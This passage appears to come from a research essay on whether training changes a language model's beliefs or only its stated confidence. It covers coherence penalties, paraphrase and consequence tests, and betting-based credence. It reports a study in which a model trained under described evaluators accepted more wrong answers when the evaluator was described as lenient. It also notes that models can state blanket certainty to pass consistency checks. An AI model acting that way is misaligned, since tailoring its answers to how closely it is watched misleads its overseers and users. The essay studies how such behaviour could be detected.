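By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, L is zero exactly when at least one probability distribution fits all the answers. An L of zero therefore rules out every violation of the probability laws among the questions asked, whereas separate checks for negation or entailment might miss some. The researcher supplies the partition by deciding which outcomes each sentence covers. Andrews also suggests giving the model a single role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles.

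Andrews doesn't test the penalty in training, and he stresses that coherence is not enough, since coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

### A changed report or a changed belief

None of these rewards shows whether training has changed what a model believes or only what it says. A model could learn to state a confidence of 0.80 after every wording of a claim without changing whatever guides its plans. It could also learn to state a confidence of 1 every time, which would pass tests of paraphrase and entailment, as near-constant certainty did in the C1 tests.

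Rewards for agreement alone often can't penalise false certainty the way rewards for truth can. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues found that models tended to settle on the rule "be safe", which was too vague to predict anything. Their remedies included more structured questions and a reward for engaging with requests. They also needed requests on both sides of a rule's boundary, because a vague rule and a precise one look equally good if the model never refuses anything.

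One older system changed a model's reports without changing its weights. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, asked a model about hundreds of related claims, then used a separate program to make the verdicts more consistent while changing them as little as possible. For example, the program could reverse the model's verdict that spiders give live birth. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Training could in principle teach a network to do the same thing internally, correcting its reports just before it outputs them.

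Training can easily make a model's reports depend on the audience. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be misled, and the reward for accepting wrong answers varied accordingly. After training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers when the prompt described a strict evaluator, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. The first model accepted more wrong answers as the described evaluator became more lenient.

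The description of an evaluator gives no information about the sum, so a change of belief poorly explains why the answers changed. The effect varied greatly between training runs and didn't appear in three of the nine. But it shows why a test of honesty should include kinds of evaluation that the model didn't see in training.

Three kinds of evidence would help to tell a changed belief from a changed report:

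- **Unseen paraphrases:** If the new confidence appears only with wordings from training, the model has probably learned those wordings. Success is weaker evidence, because a model can learn a general habit of answering paraphrases alike.
- **Unseen consequences:** A model that has come to believe that the *Titanic* sank in April 1912 should reject a story in which the ship sails in June of that year. As with planted facts, researchers have to keep the consequence out of the training text and control for a general shift in the model's answers.
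- **Choices that depend on the claim:** Researchers could ask the model to schedule a centenary exhibition without asking when the ship sank. If it says "April 1912" but plans the exhibition for 2011, the training has probably changed only its report.

Comparing reports and choices before and after training would also show which of them moved. Suppose that before training a model states a confidence of 0.95, but its bets fit a credence of 0.60:

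| Stated confidence after training | Credence that fits its bets | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | The report now matches an unchanged belief |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | The belief has changed to match the report |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | The report has changed but still doesn't match |

The first two results both make the model's statement honest, but the second may make the model less accurate, since it is now overconfident. A reward for agreement between reports and choices doesn't distinguish these two results, so developers who want to reveal a belief without changing it need to hold the choices fixed.

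Andrews describes a related test that uses choices alone. A model repeatedly divides a budget among investments that pay out in different circumstances, with different prices each time. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito specifies when one set of credences and one attitude to money could explain all the model's choices. Andrews found no study that applied this test to language models.

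### Can training create a belief?

The distinction between changing a report and changing a belief assumes that the model had a definite belief before training, and it may not have had one. Akyürek and colleagues cite the philosopher David Armstrong for the idea that approximate deductive closure, or believing most of what follows from one's other beliefs, is an important feature of human-like belief. Kassner and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it answers "yes" when asked whether the claim is true, but note that a stricter definition could also require it to answer "yes" to paraphrases and implications of the claim. If consistency is part of what makes a state a belief, training for consistency can create a belief that the model did not have before.

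Suppose a model's confidence that the ship sank in April 1912 is 0.9 after one wording of the question and 0.1 after another, and its plans vary just as much. The model may then have no definite credence for its reports to match. If training makes its answers and choices consistent with 0.6, including for new wordings and for consequences of the claim that training didn't cover, we can reasonably say it now has a credence of 0.6. De Finetti's theorem makes part of this change precise, namely that at least one probability distribution fits the model's answers after training, whereas none did before.

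On this account, what the new belief is about depends partly on which answers training treats as the same. Training that treats "1912" and "15 April 1912" as the same answer could produce a model with a stable credence about the year and none about the day. Training that groups only strict paraphrases could make confidence stable across wordings, but the model could still give a claim more confidence than something the claim entails. If researchers later find that confidence attaches to classes of paraphrases, their own reward may have caused that result.

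The argument is convincing only if training changes more than the model's reports. Training a model to state 1 for every claim doesn't give it a belief about the ship. Kassner and colleagues' system raises a different difficulty, because the network and the program together might count as having more consistent beliefs while the network alone is as inconsistent as before. The argument also doesn't justify earlier measurements. If training creates a credence of 0.6, the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.1 were not inaccurate readings of it, because it didn't exist yet.

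### What each view predicts

Suppose training raises a model's stated confidence in "The *Titanic* sank in April 1912" from 0.50 to 0.90, and the change is more than a change of report. The four views make different predictions about what else should change:

| View | Unseen paraphrases | "The *Titanic* sank in 1912" | Choices that depend on the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings | No required change | No required change | No required change |
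| Paraphrase classes | 0.90 | No required change | Should fit 0.90 |
| Truth conditions | 0.90 | At least 0.90 | Should fit 0.90 if they draw on the same fragment |
| Behaviour as a whole | Mostly near 0.90 | Mostly at least 0.90 | Must mostly fit 0.90 |

Each training study tests only part of this table. Irpan and colleagues tested new questions with familiar kinds of cue, and Akyürek and colleagues tested consequences but not choices. *Self-CTRL* compared reports with behaviour, but the reports were about the model itself. We would expect the uneven results on reversed facts if training often strengthens particular sentences, but a belief stored in fragments could also produce them.

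Defenders of these views would also interpret a mixed result differently. If the model's reported confidence rose to 0.90 for every new paraphrase but its choices still fitted 0.50, a defender of the paraphrase view could say that the belief had changed and the model was failing to act on it. An interpretationist would say that the model still had a credence of about 0.50 and had learned to report a different number.
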